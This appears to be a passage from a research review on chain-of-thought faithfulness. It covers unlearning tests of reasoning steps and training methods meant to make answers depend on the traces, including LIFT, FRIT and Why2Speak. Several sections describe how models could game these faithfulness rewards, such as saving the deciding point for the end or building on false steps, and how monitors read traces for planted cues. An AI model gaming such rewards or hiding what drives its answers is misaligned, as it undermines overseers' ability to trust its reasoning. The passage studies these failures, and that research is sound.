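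Later work suggests that the first two reasons are common. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that a model can often work out an unlearned fact from related facts it still knows, which is another case of overdetermination, this time in the weights. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) recovered some unlearned facts by adding a vector, built without using those facts, to the model's activations. The unlearning had apparently suppressed the knowledge without removing it. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), supposedly erased knowledge came back when the researchers fine-tuned the model, even on other data.

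Zaman and Srivastava also applied the unlearning test to the silent traces from their hint experiments. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could test contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. Gemma-3-4B scored lower on this test but higher on their three-dots test. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that no single measure captures faithfulness. The tests disagree partly because the unlearning test includes only traces whose answer the model also gives without a trace, and three dots can replace most of those traces without changing the answer.

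The method is poorly suited to mathematics and code, the tasks on which models depend most on their traces. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* that suppressing a number or an operator may disrupt the same operation everywhere without erasing what the step stated.

### Training a model to follow its trace

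Researchers can also change the weights to make answers depend more on traces. *Making Reasoning Matter* tried this with small models in 2024. *LIFT* starts from a score for each step,

s(i) = log p(a | q, r₁, ..., rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁, ..., rᵢ₋₁, r̃ᵢ, r′ᵢ₊₁, ...),

where a is the answer, q the question, r̃ᵢ a replacement for step i, and r′ᵢ₊₁ onwards the steps that the model writes after it. The replacement comes from a collection of 350,000 facts and sums, and the model rewrites it to match the style of the original step and contradict its content. A score of 1 means that the edit divides the probability of the answer by about 2.7.

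The model then trains on 1,000 of these altered traces, including the new continuations, with a separate weight on giving the correct answer. Changing that weight had a large effect on GSM8K. Each cell gives the average step score, then the accuracy.

| Model | No weight on answers | Half weight | Full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral-7B** | 2.29, 24% | 1.86, 43% | 1.72, 41% |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 3.14, 39% | 1.81, 82% | 1.33, 87% |
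| **Qwen3-4B** | 1.40, 77% | 1.36, 86% | 1.12, 90% |

Even at full weight, Mistral's accuracy was about 9 points lower than after fine-tuning for accuracy alone.

*LIFT* presents this as a trade-off between faithfulness and accuracy. A simpler problem is that a model can raise its score by becoming worse at recovering from errors. A false step scores zero if the model notices and corrects it, because the answer's probability doesn't change, but scores high if the model builds on it. The training examples are continuations from false steps, so they teach the model to build on such steps.

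In one example, Qwen3-4B was asked whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a kind of dance music, at a funeral. The prompt already stated that funerals are sombre and don't usually involve dancing. Before training, all four steps of the trace scored zero, as expected when the prompt contains everything needed to answer. After training, the three steps scored 2.98, 3.06 and 3.02, so replacing any one of them with a false sentence cut the probability of the right answer about twentyfold. The answer had become more dependent on the trace, but one false sentence now outweighed a prompt that contradicted it. The nearly equal scores suggest that the model reacted to any false sentence, whichever step it replaced.

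The truncation score involves no inserted text, so it can't rise just because the model follows false statements more often. It also rose after training, as did a version of the main score that keeps the later steps fixed. This is better evidence that dependence increased. But the truncation score can also rise because the model has become worse at answering early, even if its reasoning is no more useful. Comparing accuracy without a trace before and after training would show whether that happened.

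In *FRIT*, Swaroop, Nallani and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of edit to build pairs of traces, and trained models to prefer the trace in which every step affected the answer. On GSM8K, the share of steps that affected the answer rose from 63.2% to 66.6% for Mistral-7B, and from 32.9% to 33.6% for Qwen3-8B. The standard error for Qwen3-8B after training was 5 points. The rejected trace in each pair contained an irrelevant fact, so a model could learn to avoid irrelevant facts without changing how it used its steps.

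### Does the training improve dependence or only the score?

Sun and colleagues trained models on one measure and evaluated them on the others. The five measures were truncation, filler, inserted mistakes, paraphrasing, and the share of steps whose unlearning changes the answer. They sampled 40 traces per question from three models, scored them, and trained each model to prefer the highest-scoring trace to the lowest.

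Training usually improved the measure it targeted. Gains carried over from the text-based measures to the unlearning measure in 40 of 48 cases, and in the other direction in 47 of 55. Among the text-based measures, they carried over in only 96 of 144 cases, compared with about half expected by chance. In one run on OpenBookQA, training Qwen2.5-7B on truncation tripled its truncation score, from 0.026 to 0.081, while its score for inserted mistakes fell from 0.132 to 0.060. Judged by the truncation score alone, the answers would have seemed much more dependent on the trace.

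Training on inserted mistakes worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model trained to react to changes in its trace may also react to harmless rewording, which is a drawback of rewarding sensitivity for its own sake.

Some of the shared gains may not reflect greater dependence on the trace. Each score for truncation, filler and inserted mistakes is the answer's probability with the intact trace minus its probability after the edit. If training makes a model 2 percentage points more confident with the intact trace and changes nothing else, all three scores rise by 0.02. The average gain across all measures was 0.013 to 0.020. Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose by 6 to 8 points, so the models probably did become more confident. Higher confidence with the intact trace can't explain the gains on the unlearning measure, which doesn't use that probability.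 On OpenBookQA, training on the unlearning measure raised that measure by about 5 percentage points, and training on filler raised it by about 4. Sun and colleagues consider unlearning the more reliable training target, but it takes about 20 minutes per question, compared with 0.04 seconds for truncation.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the successful ones earn a reward, puts more pressure on a flawed score. *Why2Speak* (2026) trains a model to decide whether to intervene, with the reward

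r = 1 + 0.3 · dep

for a correct decision and zero for a wrong one. Here dep is 1 if cutting the trace short changes the decision, and 0 otherwise. Since the full trace must lead to a correct decision, the model earns the bonus only when the shortened trace leads to a wrong one. It could therefore earn more by saving the deciding point for the end. *Why2Speak* sensibly keeps filler tests and probes out of the reward and uses them only for evaluation.

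*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) proposes dropping a random reasoning step, then rewarding the model if its answer changes and penalising it if it doesn't. That would penalise a model for checking its work, because when two calculations reach the same result, dropping either one would leave the answer unchanged, and both would count as decorative.

Jia and colleagues kept the reward the same and changed how the model learns from it. In their most effective method, only the trace's token positions contribute directly to the weight changes. They first trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on arithmetic with a hint that was right 75% of the time. To test whether the answer depended more on the prompt or the trace, they changed the hint's value in one or the other and compared how much the answers changed. During ordinary training, the hint in the prompt had a growing effect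 on the answer. With the new method, the hint in the trace had at least about as much effect as the one in the prompt. The training did not reward the model for passing this test, so the result is better evidence of a real change in dependence than a rise in a score the model was trained to improve would be.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints and added wrong hints only at test time. The model followed the hints about as often as one with ordinary training, but its traces showed their influence far more often. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness (2026)* trains for this openness directly by rewarding traces that help another model predict what the first would answer if its prompt were different. This raised monitors' accuracy by 35 points on prompts with planted cues, but did not improve it for cues against an answer.
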